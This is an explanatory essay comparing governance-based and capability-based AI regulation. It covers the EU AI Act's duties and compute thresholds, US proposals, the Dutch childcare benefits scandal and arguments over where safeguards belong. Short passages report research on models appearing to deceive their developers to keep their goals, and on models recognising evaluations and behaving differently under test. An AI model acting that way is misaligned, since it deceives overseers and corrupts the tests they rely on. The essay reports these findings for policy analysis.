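# Regulating AI by governance and accountability or by model capability

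## What a rule on AI can target

Laws on how organisations develop, sell and use artificial intelligence can take two broad approaches. Governance-based regulation requires organisations to manage risk, keep records, assign responsibility, allow oversight and answer for harm. Capability-based regulation ties rules to what an AI model can do, or to a measurable proxy for it. Commentators often classify the European Union's AI Act of 2024, the most comprehensive AI statute so far, as governance-based.

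In the United States the choice is still open. As of August 2026, according to the American advocacy group ARI (2026), three states had enacted safety statutes for the most advanced models, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each published a blueprint for a federal law. The Trump administration was also regularly blocking the release of new models on criteria it had not specified. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compared state bills and found that the most demanding ones failed, while modest ones that mirrored what the industry already did became law.

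### Models, compute and tests

An AI model is the trained software at the core of an AI product. A system is the whole product, made up of one or more models and the interface, tools and other software around them. The provider develops a model or system and puts it on the market, and the deployer uses a system in its own work. A hospital that buys a scan-reading tool is a deployer, and the firm that built the tool is its provider.

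Until recently, most AI tools did one job, such as spotting tumours or recommending films. A general-purpose AI model, which many researchers call a foundation model, can perform many different tasks and go into many products. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Regulating Multifunctionality*, compare it to a Swiss army knife and add that nobody can specify in advance every way people will use it. This makes it harder for a regulator to write a detailed standard for such a model than for a scalpel, whose purpose everyone knows.

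A frontier model is a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time. Toner and Fist, who summarised a series of expert workshops on regulating such models in 2023, found that people also used "frontier" for any model above a fixed level of risk. Having two definitions causes trouble, because a model that newer ones have overtaken drops out of the first category but stays in the second. Toner and Fist thought the first definition more workable, since their main concern was how little governments knew about what the next models would do.

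Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The AI Act sets a threshold at 10^25 FLOP, which is ten trillion trillion operations. An executive order by President Biden, since rescinded, set one ten times higher. Lawmakers like compute because developers can estimate it before training starts, and because more compute has generally meant more ability among models of the same type. But compute only measures an input to the model, so finding out what the model can do requires a capability evaluation, which tests whether it can do a specified task. A tester might give the model a program with a known security flaw and see whether it finds the flaw and writes a working attack.

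Developers have based their own rules on such tests. In a safety framework, a developer sets out in writing how it assesses severe risks and what it will do about them. The framework may include capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that require stronger safeguards or a halt.

### What "performance" can mean

People who want to regulate AI based on results often speak of a model's performance. "Performance" can refer to at least three properties, and a model can have any one of them without the others.

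A rule can target an AI system's accuracy at its intended task. A tool that misreads MRI scans is inaccurate in this sense, as is a chatbot that invents court cases for a lawyer. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) describes two cases in which software did its job badly. In a fatal crash in Arizona in 2018, a self-driving car's software detected a woman crossing the road 5.6 seconds before the impact but could not determine whether she was a cyclist, a pedestrian or an unknown object. At Amazon, an experimental hiring algorithm favoured men because the company had trained it on records in which most applicants were male.

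With dangerous capabilities, by contrast, the harm comes from the model's competence. A model that can help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network becomes more dangerous as it gets better at the task. When a model improves at finding software flaws, it becomes more useful to both defenders and attackers.

A rule can also target a model's tendency to misbehave without being asked, which researchers call propensity. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) lists a propensity to deceive users and developers, even during training, among the emerging risks. It cites early experiments in which models appeared to deceive their developers in order to keep their original goals, but notes that researchers dispute whether those experiments predict behaviour outside the laboratory. A test of ability cannot settle that dispute, because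 it shows what a model can do when a tester pushes it, and a model that is able to deceive may rarely do so.

These differences determine what a rule would accomplish. An accuracy standard would have caught the hiring algorithm but would not stop a model from giving accurate advice on making toxins. A limit on dangerous capability would stop that advice, though it would not cover the hiring algorithm. Advocates of capability-based regulation are mostly concerned with dangerous capability and, to a lesser degree, propensity. Opponents sometimes respond as if advocates had proposed an accuracy standard for every use of AI, which would be a far larger undertaking.

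### Three styles of regulation

The standard vocabulary for what a rule can demand predates the AI debate. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) sorted rules by whether the regulator intervenes while a firm plans, while it acts, or after it has produced its output.

Technology-based regulation targets a firm's actions by prescribing equipment or a procedure, as when an environmental agency requires factories to install a particular device to control pollution. Performance-based regulation targets the output. It might limit workers' exposure to a hazardous chemical and let each employer find the cheapest way to stay under the limit. Management-based regulation targets planning. It requires the firm to study its own risks and write its own rules for controlling them, without prescribing the equipment or the result.

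Food safety is Coglianese and Lazer's main example. American meat inspectors had long relied on looking at carcasses and smelling them, a method known as "poke and sniff" that detects microbes poorly. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began requiring meat and poultry processors to analyse the hazards at every stage of production. Processors must then identify the points where they can control each hazard, set a limit for each point, monitor the limits, correct any breach and keep records. They can use the resulting plan without the department's prior approval, but inspectors may review the plan and the records and take samples. A processor breaks the rule if its plan is inadequate or if it ships contaminated food.

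According to Coglianese and Lazer, the style of regulation that suits an industry depends on two facts about it. If the government can measure the harmful output cheaply, a performance standard will usually serve best. If firms work in similar ways and their technology is stable, the government can find a good method and prescribe it. Where measurement is expensive and firms differ widely or change quickly, both options work less well, and the case for management-based regulation is strongest. They caution that its benefits are only potential, because a firm may write a plan that ignores the public's interest, or write a good plan and not follow it. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals, for example, requires firms to plan reductions but doesn't require them to follow the plan.

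Governance-based regulation of AI is management-based regulation with some additions, chiefly outside oversight and liability for harm. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum apply the framework to AI. They argue that AI is one of its difficult cases because models vary, change fast and serve more purposes than any regulator could list. They classify the AI Act's requirement of continuous risk management for sensitive uses as management-based, and its outright bans on certain practices as prescriptive. They make an exception for narrow tools, arguing that an AI-assisted car brake should pass the same test as any other brake.

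The exception is more important than its place in a footnote suggests. Their argument depends on the regulator being unable to specify and measure the outcome that matters. That seems right for accuracy across every use of a general-purpose model. It is less obvious for a single dangerous ability such as exploiting software flaws, where the task is at least specific and the difficulty is building a test that people can trust.

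### Trigger and duty

All three styles concern what a firm must do. None of them settles which firms must do it.

A rule can use the amount of a hazardous material to decide which firms it covers, and then regulate how those firms manage the hazard. American rules on chemical accidents do this. After an accident at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people in 1984, Congress told the federal workplace-safety agency to list dangerous chemicals and set management practices for firms using more than a specified quantity of them. Those firms must analyse what could go wrong, write operating procedures, certify them every year and arrange an audit every three years.

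A rule's trigger is the condition that brings a model, a use or a company under the rule, and its duty is what the rule then requires. Several writers on AI make this distinction. Toner and Fist's workshops treated how to define frontier AI and what to require of its developers as separate questions. Coglianese and Crum discuss when the law should require risk management separately from what that risk management should include. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, written at the request of the state's governor, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) describe the basic design problem as "which entities must comply with which obligations".

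Bommasani and colleagues describe four families of trigger, each with a precedent outside AI:

- Properties of the developer. American rules on recording workplace injuries partly exempt businesses with ten or fewer employees.
- The cost of building the model, in money or compute. They compare this with permits for plants that emit more than a set tonnage of pollutants.
- Properties of the model, such as its score on a test of finding software flaws. A product-safety law limits lead in children's products to 100 parts per million and relies on laboratory tests to check it.
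- Impact. The EU's Digital Services Act places heavier duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union.

They class training compute as a cost but observe that policymakers have used it as a proxy for capability and risk. A compute threshold therefore counts as an indirect capability trigger. Use-based regulation applies because of the purpose a system serves. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) lists education, employment, law enforcement and border control among the uses that the AI Act treats as high-risk. Entity-based regulation applies because of features of the company, such as its revenue or research spending.

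Triggers and duties combine in many ways. Four combinations account for most of the current debate.

| Trigger | Duty | Law or proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Governance duties | AI Act, rules for high-risk systems |
| Capability, by way of training compute | Governance duties | AI Act, rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| Capability, by way of training compute | Pass-or-fail test before release | An option in Anthropic (2026) |
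| Company | Governance duties | Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal |

The AI Act appears in two rows, so the usual description of it seems incomplete. The Act uses "systemic risk" to mean large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models.

The other two entries fit their categories in the table only roughly. Anthropic's framework, addressed mainly to the US government, covers a developer only if it passes both a compute threshold and a threshold of revenue or research spending, and it lists the power to block a model as one of several possible approaches. A block would also depend on the risk left after safeguards, so a model would not fail on its raw ability alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan are definite about the trigger, suggesting a company's annual spending on AI research or compute. They say only that the duties should often concern the developer's procedures and activities,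 and they leave open how strict those duties should be.

A legislator can choose the trigger and the duty separately, but timing and evasion limit which combinations work. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a developer can estimate compute before training, but can learn a model's test results only once the model exists and its social impact only after release. A duty governing how developers handle training data therefore cannot depend on a trigger that nobody can check until training is over. On evasion, Toner and Fist recall that when American banks had to report transactions above $10,000, many people split large payments into smaller ones. The more burdensome a duty is, the more a developer gains by staying just below the threshold, so a rough trigger that works well enough for a reporting duty may fail under a licensing regime.

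"Governance or capability" therefore combines two questions, what a company must do and which companies must do it. Governance answers the first, and capability usually answers the second, though in the table's third row it answers both. Someone who calls for capability-based rules may mean a mild rule, that only the makers of powerful models must write safety plans, or a severe one, that no such model may go on sale until it passes a test.

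People also tend to overestimate how much an argument about which developers a rule should cover bears on what the rule should require, and vice versa. California's SB 1047, a bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers of models above 10^26 FLOP to submit safety plans and take reasonable care against catastrophic harm. Ball and Ramakrishnan object at length to the compute threshold but mostly set aside the merits of the bill's other provisions. If they are right, the bill would have covered the wrong developers, but safety plans might still have been worth requiring from the right ones. Similarly, evidence that safety plans become mere paperwork would count against requiring them, whether the rule was triggered by a model's compute or a company's budget.

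## What the EU AI Act requires, and of whom

The AI Act has one set of rules for AI systems and another for the general-purpose models inside them. The European Commission's original proposal, from April 2021, sorted systems by the risk of their intended use and had no chapter on models. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and by June 2023 the European Parliament wanted binding duties for the developers of foundation models. Negotiators then began to discuss stricter duties for the most capable models.

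France, Germany and Italy objected in a joint paper in November 2023. They argued that the risk lay in how people use AI, so the law should regulate applications rather than the underlying technology. For foundation models they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", under which developers would publish standard information about each model and would at first face no sanctions. The compromise of December 2023 largely rejected their position. It imposed binding duties on providers of general-purpose models and heavier ones on providers of the most capable models. It kept codes only as a way for providers to show that they are meeting their legal duties.

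The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, signed the *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) in June 2024. It entered into force that August, and they amended it in July 2026.

### Systems: the use decides

The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk. The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. It sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems, only transparency requirements for some others, such as chatbots, and no specific requirements for most AI systems.

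A system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a surgical robot, or it may serve a purpose listed in the Act's Annex III, such as scoring exams, sorting job applications or assessing credit. A listed system is exempt if its provider concludes that it poses no significant risk, for example because it only prepares material for a human assessment, but the provider must document that conclusion and register the system. Systems that profile people do not qualify for this exemption, according to the text of *Chapter III* reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman.

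This classification does not depend on a model's capability. The same duties apply whether an employer sorts applicants with a small model trained on one firm's records or with a frontier model. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act to tie the product route more closely to purpose. A component now counts as a safety component only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property.

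### What a high-risk system's provider must do

Under Article 9, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants must run a risk management process for as long as the product is in use. It must identify the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate how serious they are under normal use and foreseeable misuse, adopt measures against them, and revise the analysis as evidence comes in from the market. It must keep reducing the risks until it can judge what remains acceptable. Before sale, it must also test the software's performance against metrics and thresholds that the company itself chooses in advance.

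Under Article 10, according to the law firm CMS, training and testing data must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and the provider must manage them in a way that suits the system's purpose. The provider must also look for biases that could lead to discrimination. A company that trained its software mostly on men's applications, as Amazon did with its experimental hiring algorithm, would have to identify that imbalance and address it.

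The provider must write technical documentation before the product goes on sale and keep it for ten years. Under Article 12, the software must also log events automatically while it runs. These records help anyone who later has to work out what happened, including how the software produced a particular result.

Article 14 makes human oversight partly a design requirement. The provider must build the software so that the recruiter using it can understand its limits, interpret and override its rankings, and stop it. Overseers must also be able to keep in mind automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. No design feature can guarantee that a busy recruiter will actually override a ranking.

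Article 17 requires the company to combine these duties in a quality management system. The system must include written procedures for design, testing, data handling and incident reporting, and an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of managers and staff. With this requirement, the Act regulates the company's organisation directly. The amendment lets all small and medium-sized businesses meet this duty in a simplified way, which the original Act allowed only for firms with fewer than ten employees.

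The employer that buys the software is the deployer, and it has duties under Article 26. It must follow the instructions, assign oversight to competent people, monitor the system and tell workers about it. Article 27 also requires some deployers to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. This duty applies to public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and firms that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. They must describe how they will use the system, whom it may affect, what harm it could do them, how humans will oversee it and what will happen if something goes wrong. They must send the results to the national authority. An ordinary private employer does not have to make this assessment, but a city council using the same software does.

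For most uses on the list, the provider checks its own compliance and declares that the product conforms. Of these uses, only biometric systems, such as facial recognition, can require an assessment by an outside body. The food-safety rules that Coglianese and Lazer described similarly rely on the firm's own checks.

### Accuracy without a figure

Article 15 is the main evidence that the Act addresses performance. The article, as published online by the European Commission, requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to maintain it throughout their lives. Robustness means that a system keeps working despite errors, faults or unexpected conditions. A high-risk system must also resist attackers who try to corrupt its training data or feed it inputs designed to fool it.

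Article 15 imposes a binding duty about how well the product works. An authority could find that software violates it by routinely ranking qualified applicants last, even if the provider's paperwork is in order. But the article sets no numerical limit that a laboratory could check, as the American rule on lead in children's products does, and what counts as "appropriate" accuracy depends on the system's purpose. The provider must choose an accuracy metric and declare the level in the instructions for use. The Commission is required only to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

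*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) examines Article 15 and its counterpart for the most capable models, Article 55, and finds legal shortcomings in both. Article 55 requires cybersecurity but, unlike Article 15, does not require accuracy or robustness. The Act therefore requires accuracy of a tool that ranks applicants but not of a frontier model as such.

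The amendment added a rule that comes closer to regulating output. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems intended to produce such material, and any other system from which it is a foreseeable and reproducible result if the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. The amendment's preamble adds that the ban should not stop providers from developing the technical capability to generate or alter images. The rule therefore applies to what the finished product does, with its safeguards, rather than to the underlying capability.

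### Models: capability decides

For models, the Act begins with training compute, an even simpler measure than capability. The Commission found it impractical to list all the tasks that a general-purpose model must be able to do. Under its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model is presumptively general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or make images or video from text. This is only a first indication, and a model trained with ten times that compute still falls outside the rules if all it can do is transcribe speech.

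Under Article 53, every provider of a general-purpose model must do four things:

- keep technical documentation, including test results, for the authorities;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits;
- have a policy for complying with copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training content.

Providers of open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk.

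Under Article 51, a model poses systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. This standard changes as the field advances, and according to the guidelines, the Commission does not take it to mean any fixed level of ability. It therefore resembles the definition of "frontier" that Toner and Fist preferred. The standard also concerns general ability, so a model can meet it without being good at designing pathogens or breaking into networks, and a specialised model that is dangerously good at either might not meet it.

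Comparing every model with the most advanced ones would take a great deal of testing, so the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its cumulative training compute is greater than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission may adopt further benchmarks and must update this threshold when necessary, but it was unchanged in the consolidated text of July 2026.

### Working out the compute

Developers can estimate training compute with a rule of thumb:

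training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes roughly four more operations.

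A model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, gives:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

That is 3.6 times the threshold, so the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk. A model with 30 billion parameters, trained on the same data, gives:

6 × (3 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP

Training a 30-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes about a quarter of the 10^25 FLOP threshold, so the presumption of systemic risk does not apply. The training compute is well above 10^23 FLOP, however, so the provider will normally have the ordinary duties of Article 53. With the same number of tokens, a model would reach the threshold at about 111 billion parameters. The 30-billion-parameter model would have to be trained on about 56 trillion tokens to reach it.

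A developer can also estimate training compute from its hardware. If 16,000 chips each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second, they will reach 3.6 × 10^25 operations in about 65 days. Both methods work before training begins. However, the Commission's guidelines call compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

Further training by the provider also counts towards a model's total compute, because the guidelines treat it as the same model from the start of its main training run until the end of its use. A provider whose model starts below the threshold must therefore keep track of the total.

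### Notification, rebuttal and designation

Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. Because providers allocate computing power in advance, under the guidelines they should estimate their training compute before the main training run and notify the Commission then if the estimate meets the threshold.

The provider may argue that its model is an exception, but it bears the burden of proof and should submit actual or forecast benchmark results and any other relevant facts about the model's design and training. The Commission then considers whether the model is among the most advanced at that time, and gives weight to how far its compute exceeds the threshold. Meanwhile, the heavier duties continue to apply.

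A provider cannot avoid the rules for models with systemic risk by showing that its safeguards make the model safe, because the guidelines treat safeguards as a way of managing systemic risk, not as evidence that the risk is absent. Whether the rules apply therefore depends on what the model can do without safeguards. This seems right, since otherwise a company could use its good safety work to avoid the rules that check that work.

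The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the model's number of parameters, data, compute, types of input and output, benchmark results, autonomy and access to tools. The remaining criteria concern reach, and the Act presumes a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to a model. The 30-billion-parameter model could therefore come under the heavier duties because it was unusually capable or because many businesses had adopted it. Its provider could ask for a reassessment after six months if it had new reasons.

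The Act combines three kinds of trigger here, in the terms used by Bommasani and colleagues. Cost, measured in compute, creates a quick presumption. Evidence about the model's properties can rebut that presumption or cover models it misses, and impact is a further ground for designation.

### What the most capable models' providers must do

Article 55 adds four duties to those that apply to all providers of general-purpose models. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. Finally, it must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

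The article requires a provider to find out what its model can do and act on the findings, but it sets no score that the model must reach or stay under. Evaluation is therefore one step in a management process. The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

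A company that signs the chapter commits to writing a safety framework and following it for each model. It must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of human control over the model. For each risk, it gathers evidence, tests the model and estimates how likely and how serious the harm would be. It then compares the result with risk tiers it has already defined, based mainly on the model's capabilities. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must add safeguards, hold back the model or withdraw it. It also sends the AI Office a report on the model explaining its reasoning.

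Under the Code, capability affects what a company must do as well as whether the duties apply. The company must set its own capability thresholds and abide by them. The AI Office can challenge a threshold as inadequate, but it has no official figure to compare it with.

Other parts of the chapter deal purely with governance. Commitment 8 covers who inside the company is responsible for systemic risk, and in October 2026 the European Commission published a report on how to interpret it, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*. A signatory must assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring those who manage it, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. It must give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. It must also promote a "healthy risk culture", which would be hard to test.

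Signing is voluntary. Most of the leading Western developers signed in the summer of 2025, but Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. A company that does not sign still has all the duties in the Act and must show the Commission some other adequate way of meeting them.

### Powers and fines

The Commission has been able to enforce the model rules since 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began. Under Article 91, it can request a provider's documentation and any further information it needs to check compliance. If that is insufficient, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92 or have independent experts do so. The Commission can demand access to the model through its API, or to its source code.

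Article 93 gives the Commission its strongest powers. It can request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk found in an evaluation, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that ignores a request can be fined. The Commission can also accept a provider's promise to reduce a risk and make that promise legally binding.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine model providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if it shows that they acted intentionally or negligently. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. For AI systems, *EU AI Act Decoded*, by the law firm Steptoe, gives a wider range of maximum fines, from 1% or €7.5 million for misleading the authorities to 7% or €35 million for banned practices.

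Together, these powers could produce something like a capability limit. The AI Office could test a model, conclude that it gives too much help to attackers and have it withdrawn. But the Office would have to justify the withdrawal for that particular model, and the Act doesn't require providers to get official approval before release.

### The 2026 amendment and the missing standards

The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026, but the amendment postponed them. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, the Council agreed on 29 June, and both signed Regulation 2026/1744 on 8 July. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*.

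| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of the model rules, and most of the Act's remaining provisions |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on non-consensual sexual images and child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems on the list of uses |
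| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products |

The company selling applicant-ranking software thus gained sixteen months, and makers of regulated products gained a year. Many existing products will have longer, because a company that lawfully sells even one unit of a system before its deadline can keep selling that type and model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design.

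According to the amendment's preamble, the delay is due to late standards and to member states that were slow to set up their national authorities. Standards matter because the Act's duties are general. The Act requires "appropriate" accuracy, for example, and a standard could specify how to measure it and perhaps, for some products, what figure to reach. A harmonised standard is a technical document that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. If a company follows one, authorities presume that it complies with the duties the standard covers, which is called a presumption of conformity.

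According to *AI Act* (2025), which the European Parliament's research service last updated in October 2026, the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to produce the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and then a second one in August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, while the rest were still in development. The bodies may have finished a standard on how to run a company before one on how accurate its products must be because quality management is an old subject with many existing examples to copy.

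By October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models. It points providers to the Code of Practice instead. The Code gives providers less legal protection than standards would, because following it helps them demonstrate compliance but creates no presumption of conformity.

The Act is known as a governance law mainly because of its detailed duties on risk management, records and oversight. Because of the delay, those duties do not yet bind anyone, while the rules that depend on a model's capability are already in force.

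### How far the usual description holds

Parliament's research service says the Act regulates AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. This accurately describes what triggers the Act's duties, except that the Commission can also designate a model because of its reach. People who call the Act governance-based are describing the duties themselves, and they are right about most of them. Providers of hiring software and providers of frontier models must both study their products' risks, document what they find, act on it and answer to an authority.

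The EU AI Act regulates performance as well as procedure. Article 15 makes accuracy a legal requirement for high-risk systems, and the Commission can have a dangerous model withdrawn even if its provider's procedures are good. But the Act sets no fixed level of accuracy or dangerous capability that an official could measure and enforce. Providers propose those levels, and the authorities decide afterwards whether they were good enough.

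## The case for regulating governance and accountability

Defenders of governance-based regulation hold that the law should place duties on the organisations that build and use AI, however powerful the model. Their arguments concern context, accountability, how quickly technical tests become outdated, and the political choices that a test score can hide. Someone can accept one of these arguments and reject another, which partly explains why opponents of rules on models disagree about the alternative.

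### Harm depends on context

Two Princeton computer scientists, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), make the argument from context in *AI safety is not a model property*. Their first example is phishing, in which an attacker sends emails that trick people into opening a harmful link or attachment. In their own small tests, Narayanan and Kapoor found that language models can write persuasive phishing emails tailored to one person. But they write that "phishing emails are just regular emails". A typical one mentions an urgent deadline and asks the reader to open a file. The harm is in the file, which the attacker never shows to the model, so a developer could stop a model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all.

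The general argument runs as follows:

1. Whether a model's output does harm usually depends on who uses it, for what purpose and against what defences.
2. Neither the model nor anyone who tests it before release knows most of those facts.
3. Without those facts, any safeguard inside the model will block many harmless uses or let many harmful ones through.
4. Therefore the main safeguards should sit outside the model, where people put its output to use.

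Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to biological weapons. They argue that information about pathogens is already online, and that the hard steps are obtaining materials, growing the cells and spreading the result. Most of the questions a terrorist would ask are ordinary ones about biology, so a model that could never help a terrorist would have to refuse all bioengineering. In their later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they break a phishing attack into scanning social media, choosing targets, writing the messages and using the stolen passwords. The attacker's own code combines these stages, and the model may handle only one. They conclude that regulators are right to emphasise the use of AI over its development, with exceptions such as transparency requirements.

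The argument is strongest for phishing, where the harmful request and the harmless one are identical. It weakens as dangerous requests become easier to tell from harmless ones. Narayanan and Kapoor say it applies less strongly to accidents and bias than to misuse, and they accept that a model should refuse to produce child sexual abuse material whatever the context. They also want outside experts to keep attacking models in tests, to give early warning of what criminals will soon be able to do. They don't trust developers with this job, because a developer that discovers a harmful use it cannot prevent must admit to releasing the model anyway.

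The writer Derek Thompson objected that AI's dangerous abilities can surprise even its developers, which would justify letting governments keep some products off the market. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They argue that limits on release burden the companies that make a tool rather than the people who misuse it. Such limits also cause little delay, they say, because models that anyone can download are only months behind the best closed ones. They think governments should instead invest in resilience, for example by helping hospitals and power grids find their own software flaws and by screening orders for synthetic DNA. They concede that restricting access might help in the short run, and that governments have so far done too little about resilience. The second concession weakens their case, because their proposal relies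 on governments to start doing what they have mostly failed to do. A few months' delay would also help a hospital a good deal if it used the time to repair its systems.

Even if the argument from context succeeds, it doesn't establish that AI companies should have governance duties. Requiring email filters or DNA screening places no duty on AI companies. To get from considering how AI is used to regulating the organisation, the argument's supporters need a case in which the organisation was the problem.

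### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In 2013 the Dutch tax authority adopted a model that scored childcare benefit applications by how likely they were to be inaccurate. Amnesty International reconstructed the system from official documents in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). One input was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and applicants without Dutch nationality received higher risk scores. When the model selected a family, officials suspended the family's benefits and opened an investigation. The officials could not see the reasons for a score. Parents who asked what they had got wrong often received no answer.

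The authority's own rules made a high score ruinous. It had to show that it seized enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover the cost of its fraud detection, which gave it a reason to seize money whether or not an accusation was correct. Officials could label a parent a fraudster and demand a large repayment at once over a missing signature or a late payment. They falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and carers. Families went into debt, some lost their homes, and some marriages ended. The scandal became public in 2018 and brought down the government in 2021.

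No capability rule would have covered this model. It could only score applications, so it would have fallen outside any threshold for general-purpose models, and a test for dangerous abilities would have found none. An accuracy standard might not have helped much either, because a model that was better at spotting small mistakes would have exposed more honest parents to the same penalties.

Governance duties address several of the failures. The authority did not assess the model's effect on human rights before using it. The AI Act's postponed duties would require public bodies to make such an assessment, and would also require oversight by people who can understand a system and overrule it.

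It is less certain that these duties would have prevented the scandal. Amnesty blames the model, but also harsh policies, rigid readings of the law and obstruction of legal procedures. Data protection law already required some transparency, but the requirements were too narrow or the authorities did not apply them. Several bodies were responsible for overseeing the tax authority's use of the model, and none did so effectively. An authority under pressure to recover money could have written a reassuring impact assessment and kept using the model.

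### Who answers for the harm

What the Dutch parents lacked most was anyone who would explain the accusation and correct it. Their experience supports an argument for accountability that does not depend on how good the technology is:

1. When a decision harms people, they have a right to reasons, a chance to contest it and a remedy.
2. Only a person or an organisation can provide these.
3. If several organisations build, supply and use a system, each can blame the others unless the law has already assigned responsibility.
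4. Therefore the law should give duties to identifiable organisations, whatever the model's abilities.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people like to think of safety as a property of models because the third premise would then no longer apply. A company would be liable only if its model failed to meet a safety guarantee. Once harm depends on context, they write, responsibility becomes "extremely messy". As a first step, they would require anyone who hosts a model to monitor it for misuse and report what they find. Misuse is much easier to judge from hundreds of an account's requests than from one. They also think developers should bear some of the social cost of harmful uses, but admit that the law has no way to make them.

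Narayanan and Kapoor cite older industries as evidence that accountability can work. Meatpackers, mine owners and steamboat operators once competed by cutting corners on safety, and stopped when regulation made them bear the cost. Among self-driving car companies, Cruise took more risks than Waymo, lost its licence and fell behind. Narayanan and Kapoor believe its poor safety record was a large part of the reason.

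They add that accountability works much less well when the cause of a harm is disputed. Investigators can usually trace a car crash to a product failure, but researchers still dispute whether social media platforms caused the harms that people attribute to them, and the companies have had less reason to change. Accountability also depends on whether the harm can still be remedied. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that if a very powerful company caused a catastrophe, it would be "little consolation" that it would eventually go out of business.

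### Duties and tests

A legislator might accept all this and still want numbers in the law, since numbers are easier to enforce. The reply is that the numbers go out of date sooner than the duties:

1. A test measures a system at one time, on tasks that somebody thought to include.
2. Systems and their uses change, and developers learn to do well on the tests that matter to them.
3. A duty to look for harm and correct it still makes sense after such changes.
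4. Therefore the law should fix the duty and leave the tests open to revision.

The second premise is a version of Goodhart's law, the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that people who know how they will be assessed begin to aim at the measure itself. Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (2026), compare AI testing to the Volkswagen scandal of 2015. Volkswagen's engineers had written software that detected an emissions test and changed how the engine ran during it. An AI developer could do something similar, but the authors are more worried that a model could learn to behave differently under test without anyone intending it. They cite evidence that frontier models can sometimes recognise an evaluation. Carelessness can also spoil a test. OpenAI disclosed that questions from several standard benchmarks had got into GPT-4's training data.

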